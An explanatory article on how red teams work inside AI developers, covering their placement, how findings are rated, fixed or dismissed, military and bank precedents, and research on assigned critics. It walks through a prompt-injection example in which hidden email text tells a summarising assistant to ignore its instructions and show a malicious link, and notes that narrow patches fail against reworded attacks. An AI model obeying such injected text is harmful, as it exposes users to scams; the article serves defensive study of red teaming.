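# Red Teams Inside AI Developers: Working With Engineers, Criticising Their Work and Handling Dismissed Findings

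## What a red team does inside an AI developer

A red team is a group that an organisation assigns to attack its own systems or plans, as an adversary or a harsh critic would, and to report what it finds. The people who build or defend the target are the blue team. The colours come from American military simulations of the early 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Computer security later adopted the terms. AI developers now have their own red teams, whose members try to talk a chatbot into giving illegal advice, trick an AI agent into leaking a user's files, or find out how well a new model could run a telephone scam, ideally before anyone outside the company can.

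NIST, the US standards agency, describes a *red team* in its glossary as a group that helps the side it attacks by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. A neighbouring entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, adds a neutral white team that referees the exercise. NIST's definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming* is looser. It covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often "in collaboration with developers of AI", and mentions neither an adversary nor a referee. Everyday usage is looser still. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, many people take an AI red team to be a group of testers who try to make a model produce unwanted outputs.

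However a red team is defined, it produces findings. A finding documents a failure or weakness and includes the evidence for it and a judgement of how much it matters.

### Other people who test and criticise

Red teaming is only part of the testing at an AI developer. Automated evaluations, or benchmarks, give each new model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the answers. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team separates the two. A benchmark measures a kind of harm that has already been defined, and it lets a company compare many models on the same data. Red teaming takes far more human effort but can find harms that no test yet covers. Other teams at Microsoft run the safety benchmarks, and the red team's findings can lead to new ones.

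The boundary is less clear elsewhere. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* was a 2025 job posting for engineers on a red team that builds automated tests of whether a model is safe to release. Microsoft's red team also automates a good deal of its work, using an open-source tool called PyRIT to generate attacks and send them in bulk. It is better to separate the two by whether anyone is looking for a failure that nobody has specified in advance, because automation can't distinguish them.

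Contracted testers come from outside the company, usually to investigate a particular question. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4 and lets the outside teams use their own methods. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Apollo Research, one of the outside testers, objects in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that, until recently, outsiders often worked on the final version shortly before its public release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks may arise during that internal use.

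Embedded assessors are a response to that complaint. They are outside evaluators with access inside the company similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test for behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff will therefore judge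 the scope and quality of the company's own tests. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised.

Responsible-AI advocates are employees who press product teams to deal with harms from AI, with or without a formal role. Unlike red teamers, they may never break anything. They usually argue that a feature will hurt somebody or ask a team to study the question, and an engineer can't rerun an argument the way they can rerun an attack.

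An internal red team is closer to the builders than any outside evaluator. It can see a system early and return to it often, and its members may know the engineers personally. But they are also paid by the company whose work they judge. Anthropic says that its outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. An employee on a red team does depend on the company financially and may well hold equity in it.

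### Where the team sits in the company

Google's AI Red Team works on security. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) calls Google's red team a "sparring partner" for the company's defenders. The AI specialists imitate spies, criminals and malicious insiders, and they work with the traditional red team when an attack first requires access to the internal network. A separate group, Trust and Safety, does the red teaming for abusive content. Anyone who wants to know whether Google has red-teamed a product therefore has to ask which kind of harm it was tested for.

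Microsoft's AI red team has a broader remit. It began in 2018, growing out of older security work, and now covers both security and what the company calls responsible-AI harms, such as hate speech, encouragement of self-harm and stereotyping. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it had completed more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The team works out its categories of harmful content with the company's Office of Responsible AI, so the people who write the policy help decide what counts as a failure.

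At Anthropic, "red team" covers several jobs. *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)*, a job posting that sets out the team's focus for 2026, describes a small technical research team within the policy organisation. In March 2026 Anthropic placed this team in a new Anthropic Institute under co-founder Jack Clark, alongside groups that study the economy and the social effects of AI. The team's own page, *Frontier Red Team*, describes its mission as producing evidence of emerging risks for decision-makers in national security, policy and industry. Another job posting, *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), advertised a red-team post in a different part of the company.

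A red team's place in the company determines who its findings are for. A security team normally reports a vulnerability so that someone will fix it. A team in a policy organisation may learn that a model is alarmingly good at hacking and consider its job done once governments know, with nothing for an engineer to fix. A red team can also sit within a product group, beside the people whose work it tests. Access is easiest there, but the testers may share a manager with the engineers whose launch is at stake.

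### The life of a finding

Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a company building an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. The attack works because language models often fail to distinguish the system's instructions from text they are only meant to read. Suppose the company's red team suspects the weakness before any scammer does.

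A red team needs the builders' help even to work out what might go wrong. Microsoft's team starts from the damage that could occur and works backwards, asking what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model poses little danger as a creative-writing aid and much more when it summarises patient records. In the email case, the product engineers know whether the assistant can open links or send replies, and whose mail it will read at launch. If they don't tell the red team, it has to guess, and may spend a week on an attack that could never matter.

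To run a test, the team needs permission, accounts and a working copy of the system. Fabian and Rosenblatt describe Google's rules of engagement, which confine the team to systems that Google's parent company owns and manages. The rules forbid bribes and threats, and they bar real customer data from every exercise, so the testers attack synthetic accounts. The team must also keep a detailed log. Defenders who notice something odd rely on it to tell a colleague from a real intruder, and afterwards both sides use it to compare what the red team did with what the defenders caught.

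Suppose the hidden instruction works, but an engineer then tries the same email and gets a harmless summary. In ordinary software that would cast serious doubt on the report, but a generative model can respond differently to the same input. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that even after a prompt has produced an apparently harmful answer, it remains unknown how often it would do so again, why it did, and whether a sufficiently detailed policy would class the answer as harmful. Repeating the prompt helps to show how often it works. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. An engineer can check a finding such as "The link appeared in 6 of 50 attempts", provided that the red team hands over the exact email and the engineers keep the same version of the model running.

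The next step is to rate the finding's severity, which usually combines the size of the harm with how easily someone can cause it. This is fairly straightforward for a conventional security hole, but rating harmful content takes judgement, and in medicine or weapons it takes a specialist whom the red team may have to borrow. Intent also matters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think that a harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user stumbles on it than when an attacker works to extract it. Neither the red team nor the builders can rate a finding well alone, because the red team knows how hard the attack was, while the builders know how many people will use the feature and which other safeguards stand in the way. Each also has a motive to skew the rating, since a severe finding makes the red team look useful and puts the builders behind schedule.

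Someone must then be responsible for fixing the problem, and for the malicious link it isn't obvious who. The people who train the model could teach it to give less weight to instructions buried in an email. The product engineers could filter incoming mail or stop the assistant from displaying unknown links. One weakness may need several such mitigations, meaning changes that remove a failure or make it rarer or less harmful. The red team usually can't assign this work, so it relies on a manager with authority over the right people. Until that manager puts someone in charge, each group can reasonably believe the other is fixing the problem.

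The owner either builds a mitigation or asks for risk acceptance, a recorded decision by an authorised person to go ahead without the mitigation. Some risk has to be accepted in this example because, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues, current techniques can reduce the risk from injected instructions but can't eliminate it. The red team supplies the evidence for the decision but seldom makes it. The company's written rules determine who may approve a release.

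If the owner changes something, the red team needs to test it again, because a fix can fail or create a new vulnerability. Microsoft prepared its Phi-3 models through repeated rounds of attack and mitigation, which it calls break-fix cycles. Retesting takes time that the red team had probably promised to the next product, and the builders must deliver the changed version while there is still time to act on a bad result. Finally, someone closes the finding by recording whether the company repaired the flaw or accepted it, and on what evidence, so that a later team can reopen the case when the assistant gains a new tool.

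A real finding from Microsoft was accepted much more easily. The red team discovered that a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and that a specially made file could give an attacker access to internal resources. The service was updated to a secure version, and the component was isolated from the network. There was little to argue about because the flaw was of a familiar type and a safe version already existed. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say who rated the flaw, how long the fix took or whether anyone tested it again.

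### What the team asks for and what it gives

The central tension of a red team's job is that it depends on the people whose work it criticises. At almost every stage it needs the builders' access, knowledge or labour. It needs their labour because a team like Microsoft's is responsible for identifying risks, while the product teams have the resources to fix them. Yet the red team's report delays the builders' work and exposes their mistakes, sometimes in front of their managers.

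The builders gain from the exchange, because a flaw that a colleague reports before launch does less harm than one that a customer or journalist discovers afterwards. But the gain is uncertain, arrives later and goes mostly to the company and its users, while the burden falls immediately on a particular engineer with a deadline. Goodwill on both sides doesn't remove that mismatch. People in the field disagree about whether a red team handles it better by keeping its distance from the builders or by working closely with them.

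Outside assessors face a similar problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for them include time to fix findings before publication. An assessor who can publish has some leverage once that time runs out, while an internal team usually has only the company's own channels.

### How a finding can fail to lead to repair

A finding can leave the normal process in six ways. Most of these can be either legitimate or improper, and the two cases can look identical in a tracking system.

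| What happens | Legitimate when | A failure of process when |
|---|---|---|
| The builders dispute the finding as false | They reran the test under the same conditions and can explain the result | They tried it once, or on another version of the model |
| Someone downgrades it | A new fact supports the lower rating, such as a safeguard that blocks the harm | Only the launch date has come closer |
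| The builders defer it | The delay has an owner, a date and a reason | It joins a backlog that nobody reviews |
| The company accepts the risk | A person entitled to decide has seen the evidence and signed the record | An engineer decides alone, or the launch decides by default |
| The builders patch only the reported example | They treat the patch as a stopgap and leave the finding open | They close the finding |
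| Nobody answers | Never | Always |

A dismissed finding is one that the builders or their managers reject, downgrade, postpone without a date or leave unanswered. They may be right to dismiss it, because red teams make mistakes and some of their attacks depend on conditions that no real user or attacker would meet. Shipping a product with known weaknesses doesn't prove negligence either. If Bullwinkel and colleagues are right about the technology, a company that waited until its email assistant could resist every injected instruction would never release it.

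A patch that is too narrow is the hardest failure to notice, because the problem is recorded as fixed. Suppose the engineers block the exact sentence that the red team hid in its email, so the original test now passes. A scammer who rewords the sentence or writes it in another language still gets the link through. Only a retest with new variants exposes this, which is one reason to let the red team, rather than the owner of the fix, decide how to retest.

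A red team that disagrees with a decision to downgrade or defer a finding can escalate, which means taking the dispute to someone with more authority than the people who declined to act. It can then quote their reasons and answer them. When nobody has replied, the team has no reasons to answer and no decision to overturn. It must first work out whether the recipients are refusing to act or have too many messages to keep up with.

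## The case for independence and the case for working closely

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and banks employed people to criticise their colleagues' work long before AI developers existed. Much of their published advice is about where these critics should sit and who they should report to.

### What the military texts ask for

In 2003 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed red teams across the Pentagon and found their record mixed. Its report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, attributes much of the difficulty to a trade-off between independence and interaction. The bureaucracy may "capture" a team, or its members may give up their own independence by guessing what their sponsor wants to hear. But a team that stays far from the decisions and rarely talks to the blue team becomes "just another sideline critic",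 and the task force says the Pentagon already has plenty of those without paying for more.

The task force's main remedy is "top cover", meaning support from someone senior enough to protect the team when its findings are unwelcome and to make sure that others consider them seriously, even if they don't accept them. In return, the team has to be timely and relevant and keep its findings confidential, because decision-makers stop trusting a team that leaks. The task force also wants red teams to start early. Officers from Joint Forces Command, which ran large military experiments, told it that critics should arrive before people have invested a lot of money, and their egos and careers, in a concept. But a heavy-handed review at the very beginning can kill a good idea.

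The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) gives most of the same duties to a sponsor, who sets the question, grants the authority and must be prepared to act on the answer. It also warns that an unscrupulous sponsor can use a red team selectively for "hatchet jobs". A powerful sponsor can therefore hurt a red team as well as help it, because engineers who have seen the team used to end a rival's project have good reason to keep it away from their own.

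The Ministry would ideally assemble a new team of about six people for each project, some of them specialists and others clever people who don't know the subject. The AI red teams at Microsoft, Google and Anthropic are standing teams. They carry their knowledge from one model to the next, but they also have years to grow attached to the people whose work they test.

Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) is the best-known civilian treatment of red teaming. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming* (2025), Zenko recalls that he drew on the experience of more than 100 practitioners for the book, which he wrote while a fellow at a foreign-policy think tank. Its first rule is that the boss must want the red team. According to a review from NDU Press (2017), a team does no good as cover for a decision already made, or when it is forced on leaders who don't intend to listen. Another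 rule is that the team should be "Outside and Objective, While Inside and Aware", which restates the Pentagon's trade-off as an instruction to have both.

The book excerpt published with WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015) describes how the CIA failed to get an assessment of its detention and interrogation programme that was both independent and informed. After September 2001, the agency relied on the staff who ran the programme, and on contractors who profited from it, to judge whether it worked. They concluded that it worked very well. The only external analysis relied on two reviewers, one of whom admitted lacking the necessary expertise, while the other reported not having the necessary information.

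### Effective challenge in banks

Bank supervisors came to the subject through models, by which they mean quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as the likely losses on a set of loans. A bank that trusts a bad model can lose a great deal of money. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, therefore asked banks for "effective challenge": critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

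Effective challenge in this sense depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives improve when the challengers are separate from the developers and when the bank pays them for the quality of their criticism. Competence covers technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. Under the guidance, validators, the staff who check models, were supposed to have the authority to escalate their findings.

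The supervisors treated independence as a means to good incentives and "not an end in itself". Developers could do some of the validation themselves, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did more testing. They also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for a pattern of real cases in which validation had changed a model or its use. Anyone can apply the same test to an AI red team by asking which releases its findings have changed. It would be a bad sign if a team reported to senior people but had no such cases, although a team that had only ever tested sound products would also have none.

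The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter dated April 17, 2026, replaced SR 11-7. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and calls for expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It places less weight on the organisation chart, since it judges validation by the rigour of the review. It is also less strict. The 2011 guidance directed banks to stop using a model with significant deficiencies, or to use it only under very tight constraints, until they had resolved them. The replacement contains no such instruction, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

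The 2026 guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Nobody can cite it as a current rule for testing chatbots, even inside a bank, and neither version was addressed to AI developers. The reasoning is still useful, particularly the point that a critic with two of the three ingredients may achieve nothing. For example, a brilliant and independent tester may have no effect if every product manager can ignore them.

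### Why distance helps, and what it costs

One argument for independence is that people who design a system have reasons to want it to succeed and share the assumptions that produced its flaws. Developers who test for the failures they thought of while building will mostly find that they have already dealt with them. *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, a slide deck for managers choosing a security assessment, gives "You Find What You Look For" as a reason not to let developers red-team their own system.

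Another argument for independence is that a critic who works alongside the builders comes to resemble them. Zenko describes employees who gradually adopt the preferences of their bosses and workplace, and thinks the effect is especially strong in jobs that require deep immersion in a narrow technical field. Many jobs at an AI developer fit that description. The change can happen without anyone being dishonest. After a year of hearing that a certain attack is unrealistic, a tester may stop trying it.

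Criticising a project can also harm the critic's career. The Defense Science Board gives the example of an engineer on a red team who has to challenge the chief engineer, for whom the engineer used to work and will work again. Some people would speak up anyway, but an organisation shouldn't rely on having hired them. Red teamers risk less by being candid if somebody outside the project decides their pay and next post.

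The Pentagon's missile defence programme shows the drawback of keeping red teams at a distance. In one long-running project, about half a dozen young officers and civilian engineers at a time had to invent ways of defeating American missile defences. They received no classified information about the system and worked with commercial software and standard machine tools. In several cases they built countermeasures that worked in flight tests, showing, as intended, what an unsophisticated enemy could manage. Yet the task force couldn't tell whether the project had much effect on the missile defence programme. Other red teams there also had little contact with the builders, and the threats they described tended to have little influence on the design.

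An outside team also has to convince people to take its findings seriously. The UK Ministry of Defence expects the original planners to resent and mistrust the team, and notes that hostile people can easily dismiss its work if its leader lacks credibility. If the team reports an attack that an existing safeguard already blocks, engineers will trust its next report less.

### Why closeness helps, and what it costs

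The case for working closely is that engineers know which parts of a system they rushed and which safeguards they never tested, and they're more likely to tell someone they trust. Knowing this makes the red team's attacks more relevant. If the conversation starts at the design stage, repairs are also easier, because the engineers can alter a plan instead of a finished product. The US Air Force's red team worked this way, according to the Defense Science Board. The team recommended improvements as well as exposing weaknesses, and it counted itself successful when its data changed a development plan or a purchase. But it also listed independence from the project offices among the reasons it was effective.

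Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make the fullest argument for collaboration in AI. They see red teaming as a joint attempt to answer one question: what did we do, or fail to do, that could lead to failure under real conditions? They object to treating it as a hunt for clever "gotcha" results. They want "blameless transparency", in which people can admit blind spots and bad assumptions without fear of punishment. They also want red teaming to begin before there is anything to attack, by asking whether the problem needs AI, and to continue until the company retires the system. A dedicated blue team would work with the red team throughout.

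Majumdar and colleagues' proposal requires the red team to accept that the organisation needn't deal with every risk the team identifies. It also requires the organisation to see findings through to a repair and a retest. Otherwise, they argue, red teaming becomes a performance.

Much of this is persuasive, and blamelessness addresses the embarrassment that makes engineers defensive. It doesn't address deadlines, though, and when both sides agree on the facts but the repair would take a month, somebody still has to decide whether to make it. Majumdar and colleagues argue from systems theory and the history of red teaming, and they don't compare collaborative teams with adversarial ones. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer to AI.

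Working closely with engineers can bias a red team even when everyone behaves well. A red team that helps design a mitigation has a stake in it, and is judging its own work when it retests. Friendship is a less visible source of bias. A tester who knows that a colleague has worked three weekends on a filter may describe its failure as a limitation, and a manager who sees only the written report can't tell that the tester softened the wording.

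### Getting some of both

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because "closeness" covers several arrangements. A red team can see everything the builders see without reporting to the builders' manager. The US Navy's security programme for its ballistic missile submarines, which began in the early 1970s, was set up along these lines. Its staff looked for ways the Soviet Union might find or threaten the submarines. They had detailed access to the submarine programme, steady funding and freedom to criticise. They reported directly to a senior official outside that programme's management who could order corrections.

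The Defense Science Board regards those principles as a major reason the programme lasted so long. The task force gives no count of weaknesses found or repaired, however, and the programme's long life doesn't show that it made submarines safer. The design is still sensible to copy. An AI developer could let its red team sit in design meetings and use unreleased models while another executive set the team's pay and heard its appeals. That would protect the team if its criticism displeased a manager, but friendships with engineers could still make it less candid. The better remedy for that is probably to have someone else retest any fix the red team helped to design.

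Keeping up the exchange of information takes effort too. Missile defence officials had tried to give red teams continuous, detailed access to the builders, but the task force had the impression that good intentions hadn't been enough. The agency's director resorted to a prominent white team to push the red teams and the builders to talk.

The NDU Press review mentions critics who doubt that a separate team is the answer and would rather spread critical thinking through the whole organisation. Earlier editions of the British handbook dealt with independent red teams, but the 2021 edition mainly teaches a "red team mindset" that anyone can apply to their own work, partly because formal teams are slow and expensive. The Pentagon's task force agreed that culture would matter more than putting someone in charge of red teaming. It also observed that the organisations most in need of criticism often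 have a culture hostile to it, so they would find it hard to follow advice to change that culture.

A red team mindset takes few resources and can catch ordinary mistakes early, but it can't supply an independent view. The UK Ministry of Defence partly acknowledges this in its discussion of the devil's advocate, a person who argues that a plan will fail whatever they privately believe. It says that arguing against one's own plan takes "tricky mental gymnastics", so it prefers to give the role to a colleague who had little to do with the planning. It also warns that a token challenge is worse than none, because a plan that seems to have survived criticism inspires more confidence than it deserves. Psychologists have tested such assigned critics in experiments.

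### Three exercises and what became of them

In June 1997 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which hackers from the National Security Agency attacked the Defense Department's computer networks. They used publicly available tools to get into systems at Pacific Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Pacific. In December 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks. The case fits the doctrine well, because the attackers didn't work for the people who ran the networks and the exercise had sponsors at the very top. But in February 1998 real intruders, who turned out to be teenagers, had also broken into military computers. The exercise may have persuaded the Pentagon to act, or it may have made officials more receptive and the February intrusion then persuaded them.

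The Federal Aviation Administration's red team, which secretly tested airport security before September 2001, had a different experience. According to Aibrary's machine-written summary of Zenko's book, its members easily smuggled fake bombs and weapons past checkpoints for years while the agency's leaders ignored their reports. Bogdan Dzakovic, a former member, told the commission investigating the attacks that the system was designed for failure. If that account is right, the team had distance from the airports and plenty of evidence, but no leader willing to act. The account is mainly the team's own, given after a catastrophe that seemed to vindicate it. Acting on the reports might not have prevented the hijackings either, since the rules then allowed passengers to carry short knives.

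Millennium Challenge 2002 is the most disputed of the three. Joint Forces Command held the $250 million war game, with 13,500 participants, to try out new ways of fighting, according to an August 2002 Army Times report reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008). Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing force. He attacked from commercial ships and by other unconventional means, and beat the simulated American battle group in ten minutes, as the National Security Archive (2024) recounts from a declassified after-action report. The organisers restored the sunken ships and continued the game. Van Riper complained that they then forbade some weapons and ordered his force to reveal the position of some of its units, rigging the game to validate the concepts it was supposed to test.

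General Peter Pace, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs, defended the restart by arguing that if one side dies on the first day, the organisers can either leave it idle for the remaining thirteen days or revive it and get thirteen more days of experiments. This is a good answer to the complaint about the ships, since thousands of people were taking part and the exercise had other things to test, but it doesn't answer the complaint about what followed. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command acknowledged in its own review that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win. The Defense Science Board judged the result "more demonstration than experiment".

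An AI developer faces the same choice whenever a red team breaks a model early in a test. It is reasonable to patch the hole and resume the test, but misleading to restrict the later attacks and then report that the model withstood red teaming. The original defeat in Millennium Challenge was at least recorded, and the after-action report prompted internal warnings that American forces were vulnerable to low-tech attack.

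### Remembered failures and forgotten false alarms

These stories are famous partly because of how they ended. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, Anderson and Dilegge (2015) say that teachers of red teaming had used Millennium Challenge as a "poster child" for bad design for over a decade. Anderson had been on the exercise's red team. A red team that predicted a disaster, was ignored and turned out to be wrong is unlikely to become a teaching example.

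Suppose managers at an agency dismiss 100 serious warnings over ten years, and two of them come true. Acting on all 100 might have cost more than the two disasters did, or far less, depending on the other 98 warnings and the cost of each repair. Histories of this kind leave out both and cover only the two disasters, so readers will conclude that managers should listen to warnings.

The doctrine has the same problem because its writers drew on experience and selected cases. Zenko's book uses seventeen case studies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Pentagon's task force sorted its historical examples into successful and unsuccessful red teams, and put Japan's planning for Pearl Harbor among the failures because the planners missed points that a thorough red team "might have suggested". Perhaps a red team would have raised those points, but the planners might equally have overruled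 it. The British handbook calls part of this error outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by how good it was at the time.

The advice may still be right. People with different jobs, in two countries and over several decades, kept meeting the same obstacles, and the reasons they give are plausible. Their agreement is decent evidence that a red team without access or a willing sponsor will struggle. It's much weaker evidence about how independent a team should be, because none of them compared similar teams that differed in independence. A manager deciding whether to delay a release would also need to know how often a red team's serious warnings turn out to be right, and neither the doctrine nor the histories include that figure.

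## Experiments on assigned critics and bearers of bad news

For decades, psychologists and management researchers have run experiments that give similar groups the same problem and vary only whether somebody criticises the plan, or who does it. These comparisons can show what would have happened without a critic, which the story of an ignored red team can't. Most participants were students or volunteers working on a short, invented task. They had no lasting relationship with one another and no product to ship, so the experiments isolate only a few parts of a red team's situation.

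### Giving a group a devil's advocate

Management researchers usually compare three ways of running a discussion. In a consensus group, members talk until they agree. In devil's advocacy, some members attack the proposed plan but don't have to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, some members build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two before choosing a final plan.

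Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in a laboratory experiment on strategic decisions, *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better recommendations and better underlying assumptions than consensus did. Dialectical inquiry was also better than devil's advocacy at bringing assumptions to the surface. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. Bad feeling may do more harm to a red team that needs the same engineers' help next month than to people who will never meet again.

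Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, offer an explanation for the better decisions. They compared the quality of each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not. Structured argument apparently drew out knowledge that some members already had but that friendlier discussion left unused.

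Other studies also found that an assigned critic is better than no critic. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who weren't. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk conclude from past research that both techniques improve on taking an expert's advice without any conflict.

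The studies disagree about which technique is better and how people feel afterwards. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than dialectical inquiry, the reverse of the 1986 result, although the groups took longer to finish their plans. The researchers also divided the groups by how complex their members' thinking was. This left few groups in each condition, so a handful of unusually good ones could have changed the result.

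*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two experiments in which business students and experienced managers played a management simulation. Dialectical inquiry left their simulated companies better placed for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Participants were also more satisfied with it than with consensus, contrary to earlier experiments, so conflict doesn't always reduce goodwill. One possible explanation is that dialectical inquiry has critics propose an alternative, whereas a devil's advocate only criticises, but the experiments didn't test this. They give an AI developer a reason to have someone criticise its plans, but hardly any guidance on whether that person must also propose an alternative.

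### Sincere critics and role-players

A devil's advocate may still be a poor substitute for a colleague who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared the two. Each participant considered a case about compensation and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, two of these people agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. A third, person B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. When B dissented, the researchers told participants either that this was B's true opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and separated the participants' own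 ideas from paraphrases of what others had said.

Because the arguments were identical, any difference in the participants' thinking had to come from what they believed about the critic. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, recall that in earlier comparisons, their own and others', the devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people reinforce their initial view, while a sincere dissenter did more to make them consider alternatives.

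That earlier study had left the devil's advocate's real opinion unknown, so people may have assumed that the critic secretly agreed with them. The 2001 experiment therefore included devil's advocates whose real opinion was known to match the assigned position, known to contradict it, or unknown. It also measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced, which was more useful than measuring their thoughts. People who faced a sincere dissenter did better than those who faced any of the three kinds of devil's advocate.

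Of these, the devil's advocate who believed the assigned position most resembles a red teamer, who may be entirely sincere about a danger but is also paid to look for dangers. In this experiment, known sincerity didn't make up for having been assigned the role. But the participants were strangers in a brief discussion. Engineers who have worked with a red teamer for a year know whether that person ever says "this one is fine", and can judge a warning against that record.

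Charlan Nemeth, the psychologist who led this research, argues in the Behavioral Scientist article *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person's real belief stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth also thinks that a majority's power depends on unanimity, so even a mistaken dissenter can free others to disagree.

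Listeners also have a rational reason to discount a role-player. If an informed colleague objects to a plan without being asked, the objection itself is evidence against the plan, because the colleague would probably have kept quiet about a good one. A devil's advocate objects to good and bad plans alike, so the listener learns nothing from the fact that they objected and has to judge the arguments on their merits, which takes more effort than many people will make.

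These results are compatible with the findings in favour of devil's advocacy, because the studies made different comparisons. Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that had assigned critics with groups that had none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters. A company can't order sincere dissent, but it can avoid punishing the people who offer it, and it would be a mistake to stop listening to them because it has a red team.

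### When the critic can demonstrate the failure

Unlike person B, a red team can often show the failure instead of arguing that one is likely. When engineers can rerun the attack, as with the malicious link in the email assistant, the tester's motives have no bearing on whether it works, so there is little reason to discount what the tester says.

But reproducing a failure proves only that it occurs. The red team may also claim that scammers will discover the trick within weeks, or that the harm justifies delaying the launch. These are judgements, and an engineer can dismiss them as what a red team would be expected to say. A team that tries ten thousand prompts will probably find some failure in any current model, so finding one reveals little about how safe the product is. The team's report is more informative if it includes how many attempts the attack took, what skill it needed and which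 attacks failed. Publishing the failed attacks also gives colleagues evidence that the red team doesn't object to everything.

*Shooting the messenger* (2013) examined the intergroup sensitivity effect, people's tendency to resist criticism of their group more strongly when it comes from an outsider than from a member. It reports that people rejected outsiders' criticism regardless of the quality of the argument. If the effect carries over to AI developers, engineers who see the red team as outsiders might dismiss even a well-argued report. It is unclear whether they do see it that way, since the two teams share an employer but may have little else in common. The experiment also used arguments about a group, which are easier to dismiss than a working attack.

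Within organisations, well-supported suggestions do seem to fare better. Queen's University's *Why employees hesitate to speak up at work* describes five studies with nearly 1,500 participants, in which a strong rationale was one of four features that helped employees' suggestions gain recognition. None of these experiments compared warnings supported by argument with warnings supported by a reproducible demonstration, so it is only a reasonable inference that a demonstration keeps people from discounting a red team's criticism as role-play.

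### Reluctance to pass on bad news

People who know about a problem may also keep it to themselves or tell only part of it. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, they tested whether people withhold news simply because it is bad. They designed their experiment to exclude other explanations, such as how the recipient had treated the messenger, any working relationship between them, any connection the messenger had to the message, and any obvious reward or punishment for delivering it. People were still more reluctant to pass on bad news than good news.

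Workplaces have pressures that Rosen and Tesser excluded from their experiment. A product manager who has to tell a vice-president that the red team has broken the new assistant may fear losing a bonus, may have promised that the assistant was safe, and will have to keep working with the vice-president afterwards. These pressures probably make people more reluctant to pass on bad news, but the experiment can't show by how much.

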